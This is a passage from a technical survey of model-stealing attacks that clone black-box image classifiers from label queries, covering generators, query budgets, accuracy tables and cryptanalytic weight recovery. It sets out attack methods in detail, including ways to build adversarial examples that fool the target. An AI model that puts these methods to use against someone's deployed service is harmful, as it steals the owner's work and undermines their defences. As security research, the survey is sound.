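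Hong and colleagues call this cooperative because both networks' updates reduce the clone's loss. They prove that this loss converges under certain assumptions. But the generator can reduce it by producing images that the clone already handles well, so convergence doesn't show that the clone is getting better at classifying photographs. With hard labels, their clones reached 89.43% accuracy on MNIST after about 340,000 queries and 52.04% on FashionMNIST after about 480,000. Both accuracies were well above those from their own runs of earlier attacks, but those runs were weak. DFME reached only 15.90% on FashionMNIST in their runs, whereas Beetham and colleagues got 85.17% from it with other networks and 2 million queries.

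Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2022), separate the generator and the clone further. They start a new generator from random weights in every round, give it random class labels, and train it until the clone assigns its images to those classes. A term like DisGUIDE's diversity loss keeps the classes balanced. The attacker sends the images to the target only after this training, then trains the clone with extra weight on images that the clone and target label differently.

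This attack is meant more for making adversarial examples that fool the target than for copying it accurately. On CIFAR-10, 60,000 queries produced a clone with only 61.9% accuracy, yet 98.0% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, so this success rate is not comparable with those for Dual Students. They also attacked a digit classifier they had set up on Microsoft Azure by following a tutorial. The attack reached a 100% success rate with 9,200 queries and a clone that was 89.11% accurate, compared with 91.80% for the target.

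In *Exploring and Exploiting Data-Free Model Stealing*, Hong et al. (2023) combined two generators, one to explore the space of possible images and one to exploit the best examples. On four datasets, the clone reached 67% to 96% of the target's accuracy.

### Accuracy that rises and falls

Using two clones does not prevent the swings in accuracy described earlier, such as the jump from 51.43% to 74.10% that Nguyen and colleagues recorded in DisGUIDE. Saving the clones at regular intervals doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker has no test images for choosing the best one. Agreement with the target on generated images is a poor guide, since the generator keeps changing those images to make them hard for the clones. Jiang and colleagues used disagreement between models to estimate their error without labels, but the attacker can't do the same because the method needs real images of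 the right kind. Hong and colleagues objected in 2022 to an attack that saved its clone at every step and reported the most accurate one. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* raises the same difficulty for data-free distillation.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called MetaDFME, in which a temporary copy of the generator produces the queries and the original moves only part of the way towards that copy. It uses the same two kinds of loss as DisGUIDE but borrows a technique from *meta-learning*, which trains a model so that a few further updates adapt it to a new task. Here the "new task" is the latest state of the clones.

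If a weight is 1.00 in the original and 1.20 in the copy, moving the original a tenth of the way towards the copy gives 1.02. Over many rounds, changes in the same direction add up, while a change that helps only against the clones' current mistakes will probably be reversed. The exact version of this technique would calculate how the original weights affect the copy after both training steps. Moving towards the copy avoids that calculation, which requires second derivatives that take a lot of computation.

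MetaDFME's arithmetic resembles the running average that Do and colleagues used in distillation, but their main generator keeps training from its own latest weights, and the slower one only supplies extra images. MetaDFME resets the fast-moving copy to the slow-moving original every round, which limits how far the images can drift.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, during each quarter of a 10-million-query attack with hard labels:

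| Quarter of the attack | CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, MetaDFME | CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.90 | 54.39 | 12.94 | 21.76 |
| Second | 61.20 | 76.37 | 27.39 | 45.35 |
| Third | 73.40 | 81.52 | 38.21 | 53.46 |
| Fourth | 80.94 | 82.95 | 46.47 | 55.54 |

MetaDFME's biggest advantage on CIFAR-10 came in the middle of the attack, so it would matter most to an attacker who can make fewer queries. Its final accuracy was nearly equal to the comparison method's on SVHN, at 95.66% against 95.40%, and higher on MNIST, at 90.26% against 79.96%.

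Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy every 200 rounds, or about 49 times in each quarter of training on CIFAR-10. Their confidence intervals imply that individual measurements in the last quarter had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.3 for MetaDFME. Swings of this size affect the comparison. MetaDFME's final CIFAR-10 accuracy of 85.24% was more than two points above its average for the quarter, so its final 3.4-point lead over DisGUIDE is probably partly luck. The two-point difference in averages is a more reliable measure. On CIFAR-100 the averages differ by nine points, which is much harder to explain by when accuracy was measured.

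DisGUIDE also did worse in this comparison than in its original paper, reaching 81.82% on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries instead of 87.93% with 8 million. One possible reason is that Rosenthal and colleagues had rescaled the target's training images to match the generator's output range, but Nguyen and colleagues did not. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a real attacker would rarely know the target's input range.

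Training the temporary copy takes extra computing time. A CIFAR-10 attack took 3.7 hours with one training step for the copy, 4.4 with two and 6.5 with five. In shorter tests, the attack did worst when the copy's learning rate was high and the original's was low. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet established what the images from different rounds have in common, or whether the method would work on datasets where they have little in common.

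## What if the target returns only a class label?

Two-clone attacks such as DisGUIDE still work when the target returns only class labels, but the clones are usually less accurate because each answer contains much less information. A label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes and 6.6 for a hundred.

The attacker gets the full 3.3 bits only if all ten labels are equally likely. If a share $p_i$ of the queries gets label $i$, the average information per label is

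$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The CIFAR-10 classifier that Nayak and colleagues tested put nearly all noise images in one class, so each label carried less than 0.01 bits of information on average.

Class labels alone can be enough to train an accurate classifier. The labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs contain only about 166,000 bits in total, and most CIFAR-10 targets were trained on those labels. The attacker's problem is finding images as useful for training as those photographs.

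Soft labels don't always produce a closer clone. *Dagger* (2026) describes an earlier attack on graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. In that attack, clones trained on hard labels agreed with the target more often than those trained on soft labels, but the attacker had graphs similar to the target's training data.

### Why gradient estimates fail

The forward differences in MAZE and DFME fail because a nudge of $\epsilon = 0.001$ along a direction $u$ almost never changes the target's label $y$. The change in the loss is then

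$$L\big(y,\, C(x+\epsilon u)\big) - L\big(y,\, C(x)\big)$$

Only the clone's output differs between the two terms, and the attacker could have calculated that difference without sending the second query.

The exception is an image so close to a decision boundary that the nudge moves it across, which changes the label all at once. If the loss is the $\ell_1$ distance between the clone's probabilities and the label, written as a probability of 1 for one class, the loss can jump by as much as 2. Dividing by 0.001 gives a slope of up to 2,000, however gradually the target's own probabilities change at that point.

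Beetham and colleagues ran DFME with both kinds of label, using the same query budgets. The table gives the clones' accuracy in per cent.

| Target's task | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15 | 97.85 |
| SVHN | 95.33 | 93.87 |
| GTSRB | 96.35 | 85.69 |
| FashionMNIST | 85.17 | 48.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.10 | 68.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.46 | 6.91 |

The clone's loss was chosen to favour DFME. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for hard labels, DFME's CIFAR-10 clone reached only 56.35% accuracy. The attack probably still works with only labels because the clone's part of the calculation steers the generator towards images for which the clone gives the target's label a low probability.

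An attacker can also learn from the target's decision boundaries, where the label changes. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Wang that measured how far each synthetic image lay from these boundaries, then used the distances to construct soft labels. Measuring a distance takes many queries because one label shows only which side of a boundary an image is on. According to *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, the method needed 4 billion queries, and its CIFAR-10 clone reached 50.18% accuracy.

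### Learning from random shapes

In 2022, Sanyal and colleagues introduced DFMS-HL, an attack that reduced the number of queries to 8 million. It brings back the discriminator that Truong and colleagues had dropped. A discriminator needs examples to treat as real, so the researchers drew 50,000 pictures by computer. They placed triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random sizes at random positions on a plain background of random colour. They also made textured pictures with up to 100 smaller shapes, and converted the images to greyscale.

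The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains a generator and discriminator on the shape pictures, as in an ordinary generative adversarial network.
2. The attacker trains a first clone on a mixture of shape pictures and generated images, using 50,000 queries.
3. With this clone's help, the attacker trains the generator to spread its images over all the classes. This takes no queries.
4. The attacker trains a new clone from scratch on the improved images, using another 50,000 queries.
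5. The attacker updates the generator, discriminator and clone once per batch until the budget runs out.

In the third and fifth steps, the generator minimises

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term falls as the discriminator $D$ classifies more generated images as shape pictures. The second, $L_{\text{class}}$, is the class diversity loss that DisGUIDE also uses, computed here from a single clone's outputs. In a test with smaller networks on CIFAR-10, this term raised accuracy by about 6 points.

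With 8 million queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 84.51% accuracy, against 95.59% for the target. A soft-label version reached 91.24%, but it used 20 million queries, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-100, 10 million hard-label queries gave 43.56%, against 78.52% for the target. Replacing the shapes with CIFAR-10 photographs raised this to 72.83%. The shapes are therefore a poor substitute for photographs on CIFAR-100, even after the generator has learned to balance the classes.

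Beetham and colleagues say that the shape pictures break the "truly data-free setting", as do Yuan, Chen and colleagues in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*. Under the strict definition used here, the attack is data-free, because drawing random triangles requires no real pictures. But the shapes build in some human knowledge of what pictures look like, such as solid regions with sharp edges. An attacker copying a model for another kind of data would have to invent a different substitute.

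Beetham and colleagues also point out that the generator's loss does not reward images on which the clone and target disagree. They took a finished DFMS-HL clone, added a second clone and a new generator, and ran their own attack for another million queries. Accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06% on CIFAR-10, but only from 35.78% to 36.38% on CIFAR-100. The starting accuracies are lower than those Sanyal and colleagues reported because Beetham's group reran DFMS-HL on its own targets.

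### Placing queries near the boundary

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) criticises attacks that train the generator to produce images the clone classifies confidently. The cross-entropy loss for an image is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the clone gives to the target's label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the clone's logit for that label is $q - 1$. If the clone already gives the label a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 0.01, so training on the label barely changes the clone. At 0.5, the gradient is 50 times as large.

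The information argument leads to the same conclusion. If the clone is 99% sure of the label, and that confidence is justified, the target's answer provides about 0.1 bits of information, compared with a full bit when the clone is split evenly between two classes.

Their attack, QEDG (query-efficient data generation), therefore aims for images near the clone's decision boundaries. The clone's and target's boundaries differ, so some of these images should fall in the region between them, where the two models give different labels. The generator minimises

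$$L_G = L_{\text{clf}} + \alpha L_{\text{harm}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}$$

$L_{\text{clf}}$ is the usual classification loss, which falls as the clone assigns each image to a class chosen in advance. The *harmony loss* $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the variance of the clone's outputs for an image, averaged over the batch:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(x) - \bar{s}(x)\big)^2$$

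Here $s_k(x)$ is the output for class $k$ and $\bar{s}(x)$ is the mean over all classes. Three invented answers show its effect:

| Clone's probabilities | Position of the image | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Well inside one class | 0.209 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | On the boundary between two classes | 0.056 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Where all three classes meet | 0 |

Used alone, the harmony loss would draw every image to the point where all the classes meet. The *diversity loss* $L_{\text{div}}$ counters this by making images of the same class less alike, which is meant to spread them along the boundaries.

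QEDG also gets extra training examples without sending more queries. The attacker stores each image with the target's label. If the clone gives the same label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and assumes the target's label would stay the same. Pei and colleagues found that flips and rotations rarely changed the target's labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the clone and target disagree, the attacker leaves the image unchanged and gives it five times as much weight in training.

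The budgets were far smaller than DFMS-HL's. The table compares QEDG with the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, which Pei and colleagues ran themselves.

| Target's task | QEDG, queries | QEDG, accuracy (%) | Zhang and colleagues, queries | Zhang and colleagues, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 80.24 | 20,000 | 64.42 |
| FashionMNIST | 5,000 | 54.95 | 20,000 | 46.95 |
| SVHN | 30,000 | 66.58 | 50,000 | 57.42 |
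| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.86 | 50,000 | 39.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200,000 | 22.32 | 400,000 | 20.08 |

On a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft Azure, QEDG needed 20,000 queries to match the accuracy that the earlier attack reached with 100,000.

Pei and colleagues also measured agreement between clone and target with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The CIFAR-10 clone scored 39.45%, meaning it gave the same answer as the target on about 45% of test images. That is too low for the clone to replace the target, but it was more useful for preparing attacks, since 78.64% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target. However, they allowed changes of up to 32/255 per pixel, more than ten times the limit that Beetham and colleagues used.

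The evidence that boundary images are what helped is weaker than the overall results suggest. Pei and colleagues tried different combinations of the three additions on CIFAR-10:

| Additions used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Harmony loss only | 23.1 |
| Diversity loss only | 40.8 |
| Harmony and diversity losses | 38.8 |
| Diversity loss and flipped images | 41.9 |
| All three | 43.8 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the diversity loss. Adding the harmony loss to it lowered accuracy by 2 points without the flipped images and raised accuracy by 1.9 points with them. Differences this small could be due to chance.

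### Copying resistance to adversarial examples

Owners can make a classifier harder to fool through *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This takes much more computing power than ordinary training, so the resulting robustness is worth stealing too. Yuan and colleagues designed the DFHL-RS attack to copy this robustness from hard labels alone.

Its queries are *high-entropy examples*, images that the clone finds hard to classify. The attacker starts from a generated image and changes it in ten steps:

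$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.03\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(C(x_t))\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy formula from the start of this section, applied to the clone's probabilities for one image. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the clone less certain. The total change can be large, since the attacker isn't trying to hide it.

An earlier method made *uncertain examples* by pushing the clone's probabilities $q$ towards equal values $u$ for all classes. Yuan and colleagues found that these images gathered where all the classes met, while high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries. They attribute this to the different objectives, but as written in their paper the objectives are equivalent. With natural logarithms,

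$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,u) = \ln K - H(q)$$

so reducing the divergence is the same as raising the entropy. The objectives could differ in practice if the code calculated the divergence in the opposite direction.

The older method also limited how much each image could change, and removing this limit seems to improve robustness more than changing the objective does. In a test that started from real photographs, the high-entropy method gave 18.98% accuracy on adversarial examples. Accuracy fell to 18.26% with the older objective and to 15.90% with the limit restored.

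The full attack repeats two stages 300 times. In the first, the attacker briefly trains the generator with a class diversity loss to produce 256 images that the clone assigns to randomly chosen classes, then stores the images. In the second, the attacker updates the clone 500 times. For each update, the attacker draws 256 stored images, distorts them, turns them into high-entropy examples and queries the target for their labels. The attack makes 300 × 500 × 256 = 38.4 million queries from only 76,800 generated images, so the attacker queries altered versions of each image about 500 times on average.

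The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, which can change each pixel by up to 8/255 here.

| Task | Model | Ordinary images (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Target | 82.57 | 47.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clone | 77.86 | 39.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Target | 56.76 | 26.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clone | 51.94 | 19.30 |

The CIFAR-10 clone kept 94% of the target's ordinary accuracy and 82% of its robust accuracy. Adversarially training the clone on the generated images worked much worse, giving 36.15% accuracy on ordinary images and 11.43% under attack. Copying the target's decision boundaries therefore gave the clone robustness that it could not easily have learned by itself. With half as many queries, the clone still reached 73.81% to 75.79% accuracy on ordinary images and 34.73% to 36.42% under attack, depending on which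 part of the procedure the researchers shortened.

A robust clone is also better for attacking a robust target. Adversarial examples made with it in 20 small steps fooled the target 24.59% of the time, compared with 14.52% for a DFMS-HL clone and 31.25% for examples made with the target's own gradients. But the method depends on a very large number of queries. When Pei and colleagues ran it on a different CIFAR-10 target with a million queries, the clone reached only 34.82%.

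### Carefully designed noise

A generator may not be necessary. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, made their images by blending noise at several scales. For a CIFAR-10 image, they drew random grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and so on up to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them all to full size and mixed them with random weights. They then distorted these images and combined pairs of them along irregular outlines.

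The researchers trained a first clone on the target's hard labels and used it to adjust the images until they were easier to tell apart. They then trained a final clone on both the target's hard labels and the first clone's soft labels. Those soft labels can't add any information about the target beyond what its hard labels provided, but they may make training smoother.

A clone trained on plain noise reached 13.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Blending noise at several scales added 59 points, and the other changes to the images added 5. Adjusting the images with the first clone added 3 more points, and using its soft labels added 2. The final accuracy was 83.41%, compared with 95.21% for the target. On CIFAR-100, the clone reached 52.85% and the target 78.36%. The large gain from blending noise fits the earlier results with Dead Leaves images and abstract pictures.

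The budget was 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for CIFAR-100. The attacker would need more queries than that, because the images change after the first clone's training and would need new labels. The same problem affects the comparison with DFHL-RS, which got 76.50% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of images but normally queries each image hundreds of times.

The method also worked on small medical images, though less well on some tasks. A clone of a blood-cell classifier reached 73.98% accuracy, compared with 98.19% for the target. Results also depended on the clone's architecture. AlexNet, an older type of network, reached only 61.30% when copying the same CIFAR-10 target.

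### Recovering weights from labels

Cryptographers have shown that hard labels can reveal a network's actual weights. Their attacks use no training data or generator, and apply to networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network's decision boundaries consist of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker can find many bends, measure the direction of the boundary on each side, and use these measurements to work out the neurons' weights layer by layer.

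Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, gave the first method whose number of queries and running time both grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Researchers had demonstrated the previous method only on networks with up to four neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, copied MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. A test on random inputs is easier to set up than one on real digits, but the rate of agreement on real digits may be different.

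In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. This took about 2.1 billion queries and 12.65 hours.

These attacks generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send arbitrary, very precise numbers, which an ordinary image service wouldn't accept. They are far from practical against the networks used in most model-stealing experiments, but they show that a network's weights can in principle be recovered even when the probabilities are hidden. Even a copy that matches the target on every label may have different logits, since doubling every logit, for example, leaves the labels unchanged.

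### How much protection do hard labels give?

Hard labels protect a model less than DFME's results suggest. With hard labels, DFME lost almost 20 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but DisGUIDE lost only about 6 while using less than half as many queries. On CIFAR-100, with equal budgets, DisGUIDE lost about 7. CaBaGE, a later method by Rosenthal and colleagues, improved on DisGUIDE's hard-label accuracy by 1.35 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.73 on CIFAR-100, and it also had to discover the number of classes during the attack.

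An attacker with suitable photographs loses even less accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the shapes with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 92.06% accuracy with hard labels and 93.96% with soft labels.

Returning only a label protects the target much more when the attacker can send only a few thousand queries. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, gave MAZE, DFME, DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE 5,000 hard-label queries each against a CIFAR-10 target. None of the clones got above 13%. The small budget probably explains much of the poor performance, because DFME needed millions of queries even with soft labels.

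Tasks with more classes are also harder to copy. In tests by Vo and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, the best hard-label clone reached 30.52% accuracy, less than half the target's 66.08%. Receiving only labels may not be the main obstacle, since Do and colleagues found that noise-fed generators struggled on large datasets even with full access to the model being copied.

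## How do generators expand a small set of real examples?

Having a hundred real images of the right kind can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In one test, the number fell from 30 million to 1.25 million. A hundred images are too few to train a good clone on their own, so the attacker has to turn them into a much larger set of queries. The oldest method alters the images directly, without a generator.

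### Altering the seed examples

Papernot and colleagues introduced *Jacobian-based augmentation*, named after the matrix of derivatives of the clone's outputs. The attacker first gets the target's labels for the seed examples and trains a clone on them. Each image $x$ with label $y$ then produces a new image:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(C(x), y)\big)$$

$L$ is the clone's loss, and the sign function replaces every derivative with +1 or −1, so each pixel moves by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, three pixels with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 and derivatives 3, −0.01 and 0.4 become 0.60, 0.10 and 0.90. The attacker labels the new images by querying the target, adds them to the collection, retrains the clone and repeats. The derivatives come from the clone, so choosing the direction takes no queries to the target.

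Kariyappa and colleagues give the formula in this form. The original version uses the derivative of the clone's output for label $y$ instead of the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln C_y(x)$, the two are related by

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{\nabla_x C_y(x)}{C_y(x)}$$

so every sign is reversed. The original step makes the clone more confident in the label, and the later one makes it less confident. Papernot and colleagues got a better copy by switching between adding and subtracting the step every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past the valid range, where they have to be cut back.

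The collection doubles with each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the first $\sigma$ rounds run normally and then altered only $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. For $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds, the number of queries falls from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, three normal rounds and 400 images in each of three more, the total is 2,000.

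In the attack on MetaMind's digit classifier, a clone trained from 150 seed images from the MNIST test set was 24.86% accurate before augmentation and 81.20% accurate after six rounds. The researchers also drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, and a clone trained from these improved from 18.70% to 67.00%. Its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time, compared with 84.24% for the first clone. On road signs, a clone trained from 500 seeds reached 60.12% accuracy and one trained from 1,000 seeds reached 71.42%, but the less accurate clone's adversarial examples transferred at least about as well. Papernot and colleagues designed the method to reproduce decision boundaries with few queries, and accuracy was secondary.

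### Why the queries stay close to the seeds

Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method with 100 seeds from each target's data distribution, six rounds and $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Target's task | Clone's accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 62.65 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.11 | 0.27 |
| SVHN | 17.16 | 0.18 |
| GTSRB | 12.80 | 0.13 |

On SVHN, the clone did far worse than one trained on plain noise, which reached 77.68% accuracy. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute this to the queries being too similar to the seeds. Six rounds turn each of the 100 seeds into 64 versions, counting the original, so the attacker's 6,400 queries show only 100 different scenes. A typical version is three steps from its seed, and no pixel can differ from the seed's by more than 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1.

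Some classes may have had no seeds. A random draw of 100 road signs would miss about four of the 43 classes on average, even if all the classes were equally common. This may partly explain why Papernot and colleagues did so much better on GTSRB with 500 or 1,000 seeds.

The method also used far fewer queries than MAZE, which had up to 30 million. Kariyappa and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after six rounds, so more rounds would probably not have closed the gap.

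Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses it as the example of a seed-based attack. *RADEP* (2025) tests a defence against a variant that moves the image towards a randomly chosen class at each step, so one seed can move in several directions.

### MAZE-PD: a critic trained on 100 images

Kariyappa and colleagues' own attack for this setting is MAZE-PD, short for "partial data". It keeps MAZE's generator and clone and adds a third network, the *critic* $D$, which scores how realistic an image looks. The generator minimises

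$$L_G = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big) - \lambda D(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

The first term is MAZE's disagreement loss. The second, in which $\lambda$ is a weight set to 10, rewards images that the critic scores highly. Without the second term, the generator can use queries on patterns that never occur in photographs. If it were trained only on the critic's scores, it would keep producing images similar to the 100 images after the clone had learned them.

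The critic's scores are used to estimate the *Wasserstein distance* between the real and generated images. This is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the real ones. Suppose each image is a single brightness value, the real images are 0.2 and 0.4, and the generated ones are 0.7 and 0.9. Each generated value has to move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. If the generator shifts its values to 0.6 and 0.8, the distance falls to 0.4. The distance can therefore measure the generator's progress even while its images don't overlap with the real ones.

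For real images, finding the cheapest way to match up the two sets directly would be impractical. A mathematically equivalent formula uses the critic instead:

$$W = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $x$ ranges over real images, and the critic's score may not change faster than the image does. In the example, the critic $D(x) = -x$ gives the real values an average score of −0.3 and the generated values −0.8. The gap is 0.5, which is the right answer. Without the limit on slope, the critic $D(x) = -10x$ would give a gap of 5 for the same images, and the score would no longer measure distance.

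A *gradient penalty* discourages such steep critics. The critic minimises

$$L_D = D(G(z)) - D(x) + \big(\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert_2 - 1\big)^2$$

The last term is 0 for a slope of 1 and 81 for a slope of 10, so for the steeper critic in the example, the penalty would far outweigh the gain from the wider gap. The original Wasserstein method limited the critic's weights instead. Kariyappa and colleagues chose the penalty because it makes training more stable.

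Training the critic takes no queries because it uses only real and generated images, which are already on the attacker's computer. The attacker also has the critic's weights, so only the disagreement term needs nudged copies. A round still takes 2,048 queries, plus the computing time for ten critic updates.

The clone is trained the same way as in MAZE, so the real images affect it only through the generator. The generator starts from random weights, whereas attacks such as *Stealix* (2025) start from a pre-trained image generator.

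### How many queries the critic saves

MAZE-PD reached a normalised accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 on all four tasks. Kariyappa and colleagues also compared the number of queries that each attack needed to reach 0.90:

| Target's task | MAZE (millions) | MAZE-PD (millions) | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 30 | 1.25 | 24-fold |
| FashionMNIST | over 30 | 2.5 | over 12-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 10 | 3-fold |
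| SVHN | 1.25 | 0.675 | 2-fold |

These savings are approximate, because the researchers tested only seven query budgets: 0.625, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million. If each entry is the smallest tested budget that was enough, MAZE needed between 20 and 30 million queries on GTSRB and MAZE-PD needed between 0.625 and 1.25 million. The true saving could be anywhere from 16-fold to 48-fold on GTSRB, and from 2-fold to 6-fold on CIFAR-10. The SVHN figure of 0.675 million is not one of the tested budgets and is probably a misprint for 0.625 million. That was the smallest budget tested, so MAZE-PD may have needed even fewer queries.

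The reduction in queries on FashionMNIST is the least reliable, because the figures for MAZE on that task are inconsistent. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Kariyappa and colleagues report 81.9% accuracy (0.90 normalised) with only 5 million queries. By that figure, the critic cut queries by a factor of about two to four.

The saving on SVHN may look small because the task was already easy. Plain noise had reached 0.82 there, which left little room for a better generator to improve. The difference between GTSRB and CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, since MAZE needed 30 million queries on both. One likely reason is that road signs have standard designs, so even a few examples show the shapes and colours that most of the others share. Photographs of dogs vary more, so ten of them give a generator much less information about the rest. The researchers did not test this explanation.

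The GTSRB result also suggests that the critic doesn't need an example of every class. The 100 images probably left several classes out, yet the clone came close to the target's accuracy. The critic can train the generator to make pictures that look like road signs in general, while the disagreement loss favours signs that the clone hasn't learned. Jacobian-based augmentation had done worst on this task with the same number of images, although it used far fewer queries.

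The generated images look more like real ones than MAZE's do. Examples in the paper resemble a garment, a road sign, the digit 8 and a car, and each has a clear foreground and background.

MAZE-PD's 100 images came from the target's own training set, which an outsider would rarely have. An attacker would more often have to collect similar images elsewhere, as Papernot and colleagues did with their trackpad digits, and might then save fewer queries.

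### A generator that repeats itself

*Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt, using no real images, to stop a generator from producing near-identical ones. The generator receives a class label as well as noise, and a second network predicts both from the finished image. If the generator produced the same image for every noise vector, the second network could not distinguish the vectors, and the generator's loss would stay high. Another loss term penalises images of different classes for which the clone gives similar outputs.

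The clone also trains on adversarial versions of the generated images, which lie close to its decision boundaries. The attacker has to pay for the target's outputs on these images as well.

Wang and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made with the clone fooled the target. With a basic generator, 8.27% of them fooled a CIFAR-100 classifier that returned soft labels. Building the class label into every layer of the generator raised the rate to 21.38%, and adding the network that recovers the noise raised it to 26.31%. Adding the term that separates the classes raised it to 31.27%, and adding the adversarial images raised it to 35.48%.

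### Guiding the generator with surrogate images

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, argue that searching the whole space of images wastes effort. They added a discriminator trained on surrogate images, usually 4,000 of them. It serves much the same purpose as MAZE-PD's critic, but it pulls the generator towards photographs in general instead of the target's own kind of data. For CIFAR-10, they used pictures of either places or birds. They describe both as having almost no overlap with the target's classes, although "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

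They also disagree with Wang and colleagues about what the generator should aim for. Where the earlier attack pushed the classes apart, theirs rewards images for which the clone's scores for the intended class and its closest rival are nearly equal. Another loss spreads the images of each class along its boundaries with all the other classes. The table shows how often the resulting adversarial examples fooled a CIFAR-10 target when the surrogate images were pictures of places:

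| What guides the generator | Soft labels (%) | Hard labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended class only | 18.60 | 10.16 |
| Intended class and discriminator | 28.59 | 24.73 |
| The same, with one of the two boundary losses | 49.70 or 50.92 | 46.26 or 50.20 |
| The same, with both boundary losses | 77.54 | 75.00 |

The discriminator helped, but the boundary losses helped more. No run used both boundary losses without the discriminator, so the comparison doesn't show how much the surrogate images contribute to the full attack. Changing the number of surrogate images from 1,000 to 5,000 made little difference.

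Sending the 4,000 pictures of places straight to the target, as Knockoff Nets would, gave 22.04% with soft labels and 16.86% with hard labels. Sun and colleagues list the attack by Wang and colleagues at 42.31% and 26.92%, figures they probably copied from the earlier paper, since the numbers are identical. Differences in training may therefore account for part of the gap. A high success rate also does not guarantee an accurate clone, as Papernot and colleagues had found with road signs.

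*STDatav2* (2025), a follow-up to this attack, trains the clone on the surrogate images as well as the generated ones, so the clone still receives varied data if the generator keeps producing one kind of picture. This requires few extra queries, since the attacker needs the target's answer to each surrogate image only once. The generator also uses pseudo-classes, which are meant to keep the classes distinct without making the images within each one alike. The paper reports considerable gains over the earlier version on four datasets.

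### Other ways to stretch a few examples

Training a generator on a few real images predates MAZE-PD. *ALDEN* (2026) describes a 2018 attack that trained a generative adversarial network on a small sample of data similar to the target's and used it to generate queries.

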